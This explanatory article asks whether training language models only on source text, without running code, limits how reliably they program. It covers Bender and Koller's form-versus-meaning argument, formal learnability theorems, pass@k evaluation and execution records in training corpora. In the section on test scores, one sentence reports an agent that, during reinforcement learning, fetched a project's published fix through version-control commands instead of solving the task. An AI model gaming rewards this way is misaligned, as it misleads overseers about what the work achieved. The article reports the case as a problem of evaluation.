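# Does training on text alone, without running code, limit how reliably language models write programs?

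## What a language model sees of a program, and what a programmer sees

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Source code is text, so the same training that teaches a model to write fluent English also teaches it to write Python and Java. OpenAI's Codex, an early model built for programming, appeared in 2021. Its successors can work on whole software projects.

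In the first and longest stage of training, a language model's parameters are adjusted so that it better predicts enormous amounts of code, but no program runs. Programmers routinely compile files, read error messages and try out guesses to see what happens, while the model does none of this at this stage. Researchers disagree about whether this limits how reliably a model can write code. The dispute is partly philosophical, about whether anything can learn what programs do from what they look like, and partly about measurement.

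### Predicting the next token

Before a language model reads a program, software splits the text into tokens, short strings that may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a run of spaces. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python files. Because code contains so much indentation, they added tokens for runs of spaces, which let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens.

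At each position the model receives the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplied together along a text, these give the probability of the whole text, which Maharaj, Saxena and Tamilselvam (2026), in *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon*, a survey from IBM, write as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ stands for everything before it. Next-token training makes this probability high for the texts in the corpus. It does so by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came:

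$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

A token adds nothing to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, an optimiser shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L$.

Suppose the line `total += i` splits into three tokens, `total`, `+=` and `i`, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and the loss on the line is their average, 0.34. If the model had instead favored `1` as the last token and given `i` a probability of only 0.1, the last term would be 2.30 and the average 1.07. The next training update would then make `i` more likely in similar places. None of these calculations requires running the code.

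### A loop that stops one step early

Here is a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    """Return 1 + 2 + ... + n."""
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total += i
    return total
```

Python's `range` excludes its upper end, so the loop needs `range(1, n + 1)` to include n. Writing `range(1, n)` is a common mistake, and it makes the function return a sum that is too small. The correct and faulty files are identical up to `range(1, n`, after which the correct file continues with `+` and the faulty one with a closing bracket.

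Suppose that seven in ten of the corpus files that look like this one up to that point continue correctly, and three in ten contain the slip. A model that gives the correct `+` probability $q$ and the bracket $1-q$ has an average loss at this position of $-0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$. This loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$, where it is 0.61. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.39. The model with the lowest loss therefore reproduces the bug exactly as often as people make it. The loss measures how well the model predicts the next token, so writing correct programs lowers it only to the extent that people tend to write correct programs.

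Such a model can write the faulty loop less often than three times in ten, because users can sample at a low "temperature" $T$, a setting that raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales them to sum to 1. Chen and colleagues found that 0.2 worked best for one of their mid-sized models when it had a single attempt. At that setting, probabilities of 70% and 30% become 98.6% and 1.4%. A model trained on text alone can therefore be much more reliable than the people it learned from on things that most of them got right.

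Language models write less reliable code when the context makes a bug the more likely continuation. When Chen and colleagues put subtle bugs into the prompt, Codex, which had only next-token training, tended to write worse code than it was capable of. Adding an instruction to write correct code did not remove the effect, and the gap between what the model wrote and what it could write grew with model size. One would expect this from the training loss, because sloppy code tends to follow sloppy code and a better predictor learns this pattern.

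Still, the loss is of some use as a guide to correctness. Across the Codex models, each doubling of parameters lowered the loss on unseen code by about 9%, and the share of programming problems solved also rose smoothly with size. Similarity to a known correct answer is a much poorer guide. Chen and colleagues scored Codex's programs by BLEU, which measures how much two texts overlap, and faulty programs often scored higher than working ones. Overlap can miss small but important differences, such as the four characters that separate the two versions of the loop above.

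### What the programmer has

A programmer who writes the faulty loop can find the mistake by running the code. The quickest check is to call `sum_to(3)`, which returns 3 instead of 6. A debugger can also pause the program partway and show the value of each variable. A compiler will not help much here, because it catches code that breaks the rules of the language, and `range(1, n)` breaks none.

Programmers also run code in their heads. With n = 3, the faulty loop gives `i` the values 1 and 2, and `total` goes from 0 to 1 to 3. A step-by-step record of the variables like this is called an execution trace. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes running code mentally as part of an engineer's everyday work, both for single lines and for predicting how a change to a large codebase will alter its output.

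The programmer's mental run can be wrong. Someone who believes that `range` includes its upper end will expect 6. When the program returns 3, they correct that belief, which also corrects every later loop that would have depended on it. Next-token training has no close equivalent. It checks the model's prediction only against the next token in a file that somebody else wrote, and that file may contain the same mistake.

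Maharaj and colleagues also point out that people write code out of order, sketching a function, going back to add a missing import, then revising the logic, while a next-token model cannot change a token once it has produced it. This limits models less than it used to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and learn through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Such a model can draft a loop, reject it and write another, but unless it runs the code, it can only check its draft against its own prediction of what the code will do.

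### Form, semantics and grounding

Much of the argument depends on the distinction between form and meaning that Bender and Koller (2020) drew for human language in *Climbing towards NLU*. A program's form is its text. The counterpart of meaning is its semantics, the outputs and intermediate states it produces for each input. Programs with nearly identical text can give different results, as when a loop that sums the integers in `range(1, n + 1)` is changed to use `range(1, n)`. Programs can also behave the same despite having very different text. A function consisting of the single line `return n * (n + 1) // 2` returns the same answer as the original loop for every integer n from zero up.

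Grounding is a connection between symbols and what they stand for. In code, it connects a program's text with what happens when the program runs. The programmer who expected 6 and saw 3 made this connection for a small piece of Python.

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) discusses Bender and Koller's thought experiment about learning a programming language from raw code, in which understanding the language means fully emulating its compiler. This standard is stricter than writing correct programs requires, since many programmers who write them could not say what an obscure program prints. A model could also fail the standard and still be reliable on the code that people actually ask for, so its ability to emulate a compiler and its reliability at writing programs need separate evidence.

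### Where execution can enter

A language model can get the results of running code from records in its training text, through rewards during training, or from a tool it uses while writing.

Records are the output of programs that somebody else ran. Ordinary source files contain a few, since Python documentation often shows a call such as `incr_list([1, 2, 3])` with its result, `[2, 3, 4]`, on the line below. Developers now add many more in mid-training, a stage between general next-token training and training by reward. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, note that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no interactions between an agent and a computer. The mid-training mixture they built for NVIDIA's Nemotron models is 10% such interactions and about 1% logs from builds and automated tests. They leave the computer's replies in these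 interactions out of the loss, so the model reads the replies but isn't trained to predict them. Meta's Code World Model, by contrast, learns to predict the values of variables after each line of Python. In both designs, the model runs no code itself and still trains on a next-token loss, but the text it trains on includes more information about what programs do when run.

In reinforcement learning on tests, unlike in training on text alone, the model writes code, a computer runs it against tests, and training makes whatever passed more likely. OpenAI (2025) trained codex-1, the model behind its 2025 Codex agent (a different system from the 2021 Codex), on real coding tasks to run tests repeatedly until they pass. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes more than 10,000 executable environments in nine programming languages, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical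 Report* (2026) describes about 120,000 for the coding agent of Xiaomi's model. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also reports reinforcement learning in agentic coding environments.

Running code as a tool does not change the model's parameters. A coding agent edits a file, runs it, reads the output as further text and tries again. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a general shift in coding models from completing code to running tests and repairing their own failures. OpenAI's agent can also run type checkers and linters, which look for likely errors without executing the code.

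One model can use all of these. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that was trained on agents' recorded sessions during mid-training, then rewarded for passing unit tests, and built to work as an agent. "Trained only on the next token" therefore no longer accurately describes the coding models that most people use. It describes base models, which have had next-token training but no training by reward, and even a base model may by now have read many execution records. Results for the 2021 Codex reflect training on text alone, while those for codex-1 or Qwen3-Coder-Next also reflect the other methods.

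### Counting the programs that pass

To measure reliability, researchers give a model a task, run its code against tests it has not seen, and count the passes. This practice largely dates from HumanEval, the set of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because solutions to existing ones were widely available on GitHub and therefore in the training data. Each problem gives the start of a Python function and a description, and the finished function has to pass an average of 7.7 tests. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3, a general model, solved none. Scores have since risen, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scores 86.6% on EvalPlus, which adds many more tests to HumanEval and a similar set of problems.

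A model that samples its tokens can pass on one attempt and fail on the next, so results usually come as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it for a problem, one draws n programs, counts the c that pass, and computes

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then averages over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible draws of k programs that contain only failures. With 2 correct programs among 10, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to draw five programs, of which 56 miss both correct ones, which gives 1 − 56/252, about 78%. The obvious shortcut, $1-(1-0.2)^5$, gives 67%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is a biased estimate.

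Pass@1 matters most for reliability, because a high pass@5 helps only if there is a way to pick out the program that works. Chen and colleagues measured how well the model's own probabilities do this, using Codex-S, a version with further next-token training on correct standalone functions. With one attempt per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval. Choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability per token out of 100 raised this to 44.5%. Choosing one that passed the tests raised it to 77.5%, which is a ceiling because the same tests were used to choose the programs and to mark them. They ran a fairer trial on APPS, a set of problems in the style of programming contests. They drew 1,000 programs per problem from Codex, kept those that passed the three examples printed in the problem statement, and marked them on the full tests. This raised pass@1 on the introductory problems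 from about 4% to 23%.

The same gap exists in current work. After mid-training and fine-tuning, one of the Nemotron models that Singhal and colleagues tested scored 64.5% on pass@1 and 75.0% on pass@3 on SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to fix reported faults in real projects.

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong. If the only test of `sum_to` were n = 0, the faulty loop would pass, since both versions return 0. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) notes that such scores depend heavily on the quality of the tests. An agent may also pass without solving the problem. During reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team caught its agent using version-control commands to fetch the published fix from the project's online history. Tests may also reject a valid program if the description leaves a choice open and the program makes a different choice from the one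 the tests expect.

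## The argument that source code alone cannot teach what programs do

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language, which for human speech is what the speaker intends to communicate. They write this relation as a set $M \subseteq E \times I$ of pairs $(e, i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is an intent that people can use it to evoke. Understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. A text corpus contains only the expressions. Bender and Koller conclude that no learner can work out the pairing from expressions alone, and that more text does not help because it only adds expressions.

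Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict one islander's replies to the other. It can pass for that islander in small talk, but it fails when a useful reply depends on knowing what "rope" or "coconut" refers to.

### The Java case

Programming languages make a cleaner example, because what a program does depends very little on who wrote it or why. In Bender and Koller's Java example, $e$ is a program and $i$ is the function from inputs to outputs that it computes when compiled and run. They imagine training any type of language model, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model gets only the code, without a compiler, compiled code, or sample inputs or outputs. Someone then gives it a program and asks what the program returns.

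Bender and Koller describe an intentionally and "patently unfair" test, in which a model trained only on the text of Java programs is asked to execute one. In their view, anything that has learned the semantics of Java can execute Java, but the text of the programs does not include information on how to do that.

The `sum_to` function shows the difficulty. A learner that reads thousands of similar Python files will find that `range(1, n + 1)` often comes shortly before `total += i`, but those lines don't specify that `range` leaves out its upper end. The same text would fit an imaginary Python in which `range` includes it, and there `sum_to(3)` would return 10. To rule that version out, the learner needs a further assumption, such as that most programmers write functions that match their descriptions. According to its description, `sum_to` returns 1 + 2 + ... + n, and in the imaginary Python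 nearly every such description would be wrong. Bender and Koller's argument includes no such assumption, and much of the disagreement about it is over whether a learner may use one.

The claim is also weaker than it sounds. Julian Michael (2020) points out in *To Dissect an Octopus* that it predicts only that a form-only system will fail at least one test. Koller accepted a similar reading during the conference discussion, saying that unrestricted communication would eventually expose such a system. Neither version specifies how often the system would fail, so a model that failed on one strange program in a million would still fit the claim.

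### Unit tests in the corpus

Real Java repositories do contain outputs, because developers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the expected result. For the function above, a Python test might read `assert sum_to(3) == 6`. This line is ordinary text that pairs a program with an input and an output.

Colleagues raised this point with Bender and Koller, who agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such tests. They added that a human developer would first have to equip the learner to identify and interpret tests, and that it would then have partial grounding as well as form. The Java code on GitHub includes tests, so a model trained on all of it would see sample outputs. This makes the concession a large one, because it limits their claim to code from which somebody has removed every record of a result.

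The evidence counts against the requirement that a developer equip the learner, at least for a small formal language. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) trained a model with the design of a small GPT-2 on next-token prediction alone. Its corpus consisted of strings such as `(T∧F)=(F∨F)`, which equate two formulas of propositional logic that have the same truth value. (T and F stand for true and false, ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or".) The model was given no definition of the equals sign, and no string set a formula equal to a bare T or F. The researchers then gave the model formulas it had never seen, in frames such as `formula=(T∧_)`, and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the correct ending. It did so 97.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

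The model's performance depended on what its training corpus contained. Wu and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal states whether two formulas were equal. When the corpus contained only strings of the form `a=b`, the classifier performed at chance. Adding `a=a` and `b=b` for each pair raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and adding `b=a` as well raised it to 98.8%. Every string in the corpus was also true, because the researchers had matched the formulas by truth value when they generated them. Tests on GitHub are filtered in a similar way, since developers usually run their tests and keep the ones that pass. A model trained on those tests benefits from developers having run the code, even though it never runs any itself.

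### Three plus five

In an appendix, Bender and Koller made a more specific prediction. In December 2019 they gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and collected five completions. The first answered seven and the second six. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM".

The prediction was already wrong when they presented the paper in July 2020. That May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3, also trained only to predict the next token, got 100% of two-digit additions and 80.2% of three-digit additions right when the prompt included a few solved examples. Michael adds that the GPT-2 test was a poor one. GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a page containing those words could easily be a story, so a wrong sum in the completion is weak evidence that the model cannot add. The completion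 that answered seven did turn into a scene between Elsa and Olaf.

Results from newer base models leave little doubt that training on text can teach a model to add. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) tested four base models, none with instruction tuning or special training in arithmetic, on three-digit additions that require no carrying. With one solved example in the prompt, the models scored between 98.5% and 100%. The researchers also found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. In their illustration, a model is adding 347 + 231, which is 578. Replacing the activity of its units group with the activity from 261 + 512, which is 773, changes the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group produced exactly the expected answer in 51% of additions, which is hard to explain if the model only looks up whole sums it has memorised.

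Bender and Koller could fairly reply that the web is full of solved sums, and that "3 + 5 = 8" pairs an expression with its value just as a unit test does. But they would then have to replace their claim about any pure language model with a narrower one, that the text must contain some record of results.

### What a learner could get from assertions

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, by William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith, determines mathematically how much a learner could learn from an unlimited number of such records.

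They treat a language $L$ as a set of strings in which expressions have values. They write $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L$ for the value of expression $e$ in context $\kappa$, where the context is the text to its left and right. The learner can consult an assertion oracle, a black box that reports whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

$$\aleph_L(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

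Querying the oracle is like finding out whether `assert e == e'` would pass at a given point in a program. The oracle provides much more help than a real corpus, because the learner chooses the questions and every answer is correct.

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Sums of whole numbers meet this condition, since `2+6` is 8 everywhere. Most code does not, since even assigning a local variable breaks it, as when `sum_to` assigns `total`.

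The standard for success is called emulation. It involves two programs. The emulator, $\mu$, may query the oracle and turns each expression into a stored representation. The comparer, $\delta$, has no access to the oracle. It receives two representations and a context, and decides whether the expressions have the same value there. A class of languages is emulatable if one such pair of programs gives the right answer for every language in the class, every context, and every two expressions valid in it:

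$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]_L = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!]_L \iff \delta(\mu_L(e), \mu_L(e') \mid \kappa)$$

In a language model, $\mu$ roughly corresponds to what the model has stored by the end of training, and $\delta$ to how it later uses that knowledge.

Theorem 1 states that the class of strongly transparent languages is emulatable, and its proof is a short procedure. The emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first. It uses the oracle to check whether each one equals the expression, and returns the position of the first that does. In a language with only digits and plus signs, the empty string has position 0, `0` has position 1, `1` has position 2, and so on. For `2+2`, the first equal string is `4`, so the emulator returns 5. It also returns 5 for `3+1`, and it returns 6 for `2+3`. Two expressions are equal exactly when their positions match, so the comparer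 only has to compare positions. The search always ends because the list includes the expression itself.

The procedure can be very slow. If the plus sign comes after the digits in the ordering, `99+99` takes 362 queries, because `198` is at position 361. The learner also never discovers that position 5 stands for the number four. It learns only which expressions have the same value, and Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires more than that.

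### The hidden number

Theorem 2 shows that emulation can be impossible without strong transparency. The proof uses tiny Python programs of this kind, with a whole number in place of `n`:

```python
def leq():
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each has a twin that ends in `print(True)` instead. `M` is a constant whose value $m$ the learner cannot see. This value may be any whole number or infinity, and each value defines a separate language $L_m$. To emulate all these languages, the learner must be able to tell for every `n` whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`, which means knowing whether `n` is less than $m$.

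Suppose that $m$ is infinite and the learner asks about the programs with `n` equal to 0, 3 and 7. The oracle says each time that `leq()` equals `True`. The learner has to stop asking at some point, and suppose it stops here. An opponent can now point to the language with $m = 8$, which gives the same three answers:

| Value of `leq()` | n = 0 | n = 3 | n = 7 | n = 8 (not asked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
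| $m = 8$ | True | True | True | False |
| $m = \infty$ | True | True | True | True |

The learner has stored the same representations in both cases, so it gives the same answer about `n = 8` in both, and one of those answers must be wrong. Asking about 8 as well does not help, because the opponent then switches to $m = 9$. In general, if the largest number the learner asked about is $n_q$, the opponent picks $m = n_q + 1$, so no finite list of questions is enough.

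### How much the theorem shows

Emulation allows no errors. A learner that is right about every `n` up to a trillion but wrong about one larger `n` has failed. Merrill and his co-authors acknowledge this and suggest a version that tolerates errors as future work. Cheng and Cotterell derive a graded bound instead, for human language, in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026). Merrill and his co-authors also note that the problem becomes easy if `n` has a maximum, because the learner can then find $m$ by binary search, halving the range of possibilities with each question. If `n` never goes above 1,000, ten questions are enough.

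The learner can therefore also do very well when `n` has no maximum. Suppose one program in 10,000 uses a number above 1,000. A learner that asks those ten questions and guesses about larger numbers will be wrong on at most one program in 10,000. The errors would all involve the same kind of unusual input, so they could be serious for anyone who needs that input. But the theorem is compatible with a very low error rate, and reliability is measured by error rate.

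The theorem also concerns a class of languages chosen to be hard, whereas Java is a single language. If the learner knew in advance that $m$ was 8, it could emulate $L_8$ without asking anything. The difficulty arises because infinitely many languages agree with everything the learner has seen so far and differ later. Whether a neural network learning Java faces such an open choice is an empirical question that cannot be settled by the proof.

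Wu and colleagues have some evidence that context makes learning harder. They changed their logic language so that `(¬T)`, "not true", in one part of a formula turns any T in the neighbouring part into an F, which meant the language was no longer strongly transparent. The model's accuracy at evaluating formulas fell from 97.0% to 91.1%, still far above chance, and varied much more across the frames. The classifier's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%.

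Merrill later argued the other side. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a perfect model of text could be used to work out which sentences entail which others, provided that authors try to be informative and brief. In their simplest case, authors pick at random among the sentences they believe. One sentence then entails another exactly when an author who has written the first is as likely to write the second as to repeat the first. But they estimate that doing this by counting frequencies would take about $10^{10}$ sentences of text for four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ for ten-word sentences. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that a similar test on real language models detected entailment well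 above chance, so the models had picked up some semantics from text. But the test worked in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts, which they attributed to people repeating themselves more than the theory assumed.

### Would running the programs help?

Theorem 2 is about learners that only see assertions. To check whether it proves that models need to run code, we can give the learner an interpreter that knows $m$ while keeping the definition of `M` hidden. The learner can then run any finite number of these programs.

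Running the program with `n = 7` prints `True`, but the oracle had already reported that `leq()` equals `True` when `n` is 7. The twin program always prints `True`, so running it adds no information. After running the programs for 0, 3 and 7, the learner knows exactly what it knew after asking about those values, and it still fails when $m = 8$. The theorem shows that a finite number of yes-or-no observations cannot determine an unbounded hidden number. Because this limit applies equally to a programmer with a computer and a model that has only read text, the theorem does not isolate the effect of lacking execution.

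A programmer at a real console would type `print(M)`. The languages in the proof contain no such program, and if they did, a fair comparison would let the corpus contain `assert M == 8`. Execution still has a real advantage, because a run can return a whole value, while an assertion only confirms or rejects a guess. Running `print(99+99)` gives 198 at once, where the emulator in Theorem 1 needed 362 queries. This difference doesn't affect theorems about what is possible, but it could matter a great deal to a model with a limited corpus.

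The comparer must also answer about `n = 8` without consulting the oracle again. One more query would give it the answer, as would running the program once. The impossibility therefore applies to a learner that has stopped observing before the question arrives, such as a language model with fixed parameters and no tools. It does not apply to a coding agent that can run the program.

### Why current models do not settle the Java case

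Today's models can often predict a program's output without running it, which Bender and Koller thought a model trained only on form could not do. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 371 Python and C++ programs without letting them run code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort, was right 93.0% of the time on inputs that led to short runs and 77.0% on inputs that led to longer ones.

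This does not refute the Java claim, because current models have usually also been trained on execution records and rewarded for passing tests. Chen, Bucur and colleagues cite an experiment with a smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's *CWM*, in which adding Python execution traces alone raised accuracy at predicting output from 44.6% to 73.9%. Ordinary code normally includes tests and documented results, so the lower score does not cleanly measure learning from form alone either.

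Studies of smaller code models have the same limitation. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) found that pretrained models could still recover the right operator in a piece of code after the researchers renamed variables and moved conditional statements. This suggests the models had learned more than familiar token sequences, but choosing between `<` and `>` is much easier than executing a program. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) gave their model example inputs and outputs alongside each program. The Java case rules out such examples.

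A proper test would start with a large Java corpus and strip out every record of a result, including tests, assertions, logs, and comments that mention outputs. Researchers would then train models of the same size from scratch on four versions of the corpus, all of the same length:

| Training text | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| Code with all results removed | What form alone can teach |
| The same code with its tests put back | What true assertions add |
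| The same code with tests whose expected values are shuffled | Whether tests help because they are true or only because they look like tests |
| The same code with execution traces | What a step-by-step record adds |

The filtering would always miss some lines that record the result of a calculation, such as one that defines `SECONDS_PER_DAY` as 86400 with `24 * 60 * 60` in a comment beside it. The researchers would have to estimate how many such lines remained and check whether the scores depended on them.

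They would also need a fair way to ask the models for a program's output. A model that has never seen a program followed by its output has not been trained to respond with one, so a wrong answer would prove as little as GPT-2's did. One solution is to give every model, along with an untrained network, the same few hundred examples of programs with their outputs. Wu and colleagues used an untrained network in this way to check that their classifier was not learning the task by itself. If the untrained network did poorly on new programs, the examples alone could not explain a good score from the other models.

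If Bender and Koller are right, the model trained without results should do no better than the untrained network at predicting outputs. A much higher score would show that ordinary source code carries information about what programs do. The researchers should also have each model write programs and count how many pass hidden tests. If the model trained without results predicted outputs badly but wrote programs as well as the others, Bender and Koller would be right about meaning, but a model's failure to learn it would have little effect on how reliably it writes code.

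## The argument that predicting text teaches execution

Bender and Koller's Java case leaves out all evidence of what programs do when they run. Ordinary training text contains a lot of this evidence, and the main argument for next-token training starts from it. According to this argument, a model can predict some text well only by working out what the process behind the text would have produced, and the process behind a program's output is the program's execution.

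### Predicting a printed result

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The list is easy to write, because the writer can pick 89 and 97, multiply them and put 8,633 in front. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first, so it has to factor that number to predict what follows. Predicting a text can therefore take more skill than writing it, and the training loss still rewards improvement after a model matches the people who wrote its corpus.

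In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...". He was disagreeing with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, who had suggested that next-token prediction might only match human performance. Yudkowsky credits Sutskever with a shorter version of the argument, in which text is the shadow of the causal processes that a good predictor must learn.

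Suppose a file in the corpus contains the `sum_to` function, the line `print(sum_to(250))`, and then its output, 31375. A model that incorrectly treats `range` as including its upper end would predict 31626. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, the two answers first differ at the third digit. A model that favours the wrong digit there has a high loss on that token, and the next update shifts its predictions slightly toward Python's actual behaviour.

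Buggy code in the corpus teaches a model to write bugs, but the output printed below that code is still an accurate record of what it does. If the programmer had written the faulty loop, the interpreter would have printed 31125, the value that loop returns.

A model could predict 31375 without tracing the loop, by remembering it or using the formula for such sums. Neither shortcut works well across millions of different programs. A general procedure for working out results would lower the loss on all of them, so, according to the argument, training will push a large enough model towards learning such a procedure.

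### What the loss rewards and what a model learns

Several readers replied to Yudkowsky that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to the loss a particular system will reach. He concedes part of this, since he does not expect a GPT model to factor large numbers. His other example is a list of hashes, scrambled strings that a fixed procedure computes from pieces of text, each followed by its original text. Recovering the text from its hash would lower the loss but require breaking the hash function.

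Learning to execute code may also lower the training loss only slightly. Suppose that one token in 1,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by running the program, and that the model guesses evenly among the ten digits. Perfect execution would lower the loss on each of those tokens by $\ln 10$, about 2.3, but the average loss by only 0.0023. Training can still achieve an improvement of that size, but many improvements in predicting ordinary code will lower the loss more.

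The amount of computation a model can do before it answers is also limited, because nearly all language models are Transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. Yudkowsky points out that GPT-4 has to predict text that people spent hours writing, using however many layers it has. In a corpus, a program's output usually comes straight after the code, with no room for intermediate steps, even though a call like `sum_to(250)` runs its loop 250 times. Sutskever told Patel that models at the time were bad at multi-step reasoning when they couldn't write out the steps, and quite good at it when they could.

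A language model does not have to follow a program one step at a time, so its fixed depth is less of an obstacle than it seems. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained and fine-tuned language models to work out the order of a set of objects after a series of swaps. The models consistently learned one of two methods, and both rely on something close to an associative scan. The scan combines neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then repeatedly combines the results, so sixteen swaps take four rounds instead of sixteen steps. This works well for swaps because any two of them make one simple rearrangement. Many steps in real programs, such as a branch that depends on an earlier result, do not combine as easily.

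### Records of running code in public text

How much a model can learn this way depends on how many results its corpus contains. The best-documented large code corpus is The Stack v2, which *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey, calls the current industry standard. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, list what went into it and into the training of their own StarCoder2 models. The largest of these learned from 913 billion tokens of distinct text. About 775 billion were source code, and the sources below made up another 7%:

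| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of all tokens | What it can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 19.5 | 2.1% | Proposed changes, reviewers' comments and revisions |
| Jupyter notebooks with outputs | 14.7 | 1.6% | Code followed by what it printed |
| GitHub issues | 11.1 | 1.2% | Bug reports and error messages |
| Stack Overflow | 10.3 | 1.1% | Questions about code that failed, with answers |
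| Compiled code | 6.0 | 0.7% | Programs paired with a compiler's translation of them |
| Documentation | 1.6 | 0.2% | Example calls, sometimes with results |

Notebooks are the richest of these sources. In a Jupyter notebook, a programmer writes a few lines of code, runs them and sees the result underneath. Lozhkov and colleagues kept 4.6 million notebooks as sequences of explanation, code and output. Test files, which are among the ordinary source code, also contain results. The compiled code shows how a compiler translates a program, but not what the program returns.

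While preparing the data, Lozhkov and colleagues discarded some of the program output. When a notebook had several code blocks in a row, they merged the blocks and kept only the last output. A second collection of notebooks, from the data-science site Kaggle, had no outputs. For some of those, the team downloaded the data the notebook used and added a printed summary of its columns and four sample rows. They also cut the middle of long comments in GitHub issues but kept the last 20 lines, which tends to preserve error messages because Python puts the name of the error at the end of its report.

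Only a fraction of the 7% consists of results, and many of those are impossible to predict from the code. A quarter of the Kaggle notebooks load a table of data from a file, and their output depends on that file, which may not be in the model's training text. Other programs print the time or a random number. Still, the notebooks that include outputs come to almost 15 billion tokens by themselves, and the largest StarCoder2 model went through its training text about four and a half times. A model trained on public code has therefore been trained on the results of a great many programs, although these are a small part of its training text.

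### Code that its authors had already run

Running code also affects files that contain no outputs, because programmers usually run their code before they publish it and fix what fails. Suppose that three in ten first drafts of `sum_to` stop one step early, and that programmers catch and fix four in five of these mistakes. Only 6% of the published files then contain the mistake. A model that reproduces it at the same rate makes it a fifth as often as the programmers did in their first drafts, without running any code.

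People who assemble training data sometimes filter code themselves by testing it. For example, the StarCoder2 training set includes more than 200,000 functions in Lua, Racket and OCaml that a program translated from Python and checked with unit tests.

This may be the most useful thing text-only training gets from execution, because it improves the code a model writes even if the model can't describe what the code does. But it helps only with mistakes that programmers noticed. A function that fails on an empty list can stay in a public project for years if nobody passes it one, and a model will learn it along with the rest of the code.

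The corpus also leaves out most of the steps that led to the working code. Lozhkov and colleagues took only the latest revision of each project's main branch, so it would contain `range(1, n + 1)` but not the earlier `range(1, n)`, the call that returned 3, or the programmer's work to find out why. They dropped pull requests that nobody had approved or merged. Further filters and a length limit cut about 300 million pull requests to 3.3 million. Those that remain show some repairs, because each includes its successive revisions and the reviewers' comments. StarCoderData, an older corpus that *EngGPT2* (2026) describes as one of that model's sources, holds 32 GB of commits, which are records of individual changes, alongside 783 GB of code.

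A model trained on such text sees many examples of finished code but few of people discovering mistakes in their drafts. It will therefore probably be better at writing familiar functions than at finding faults in unfamiliar ones.

### A model trained on robot programs

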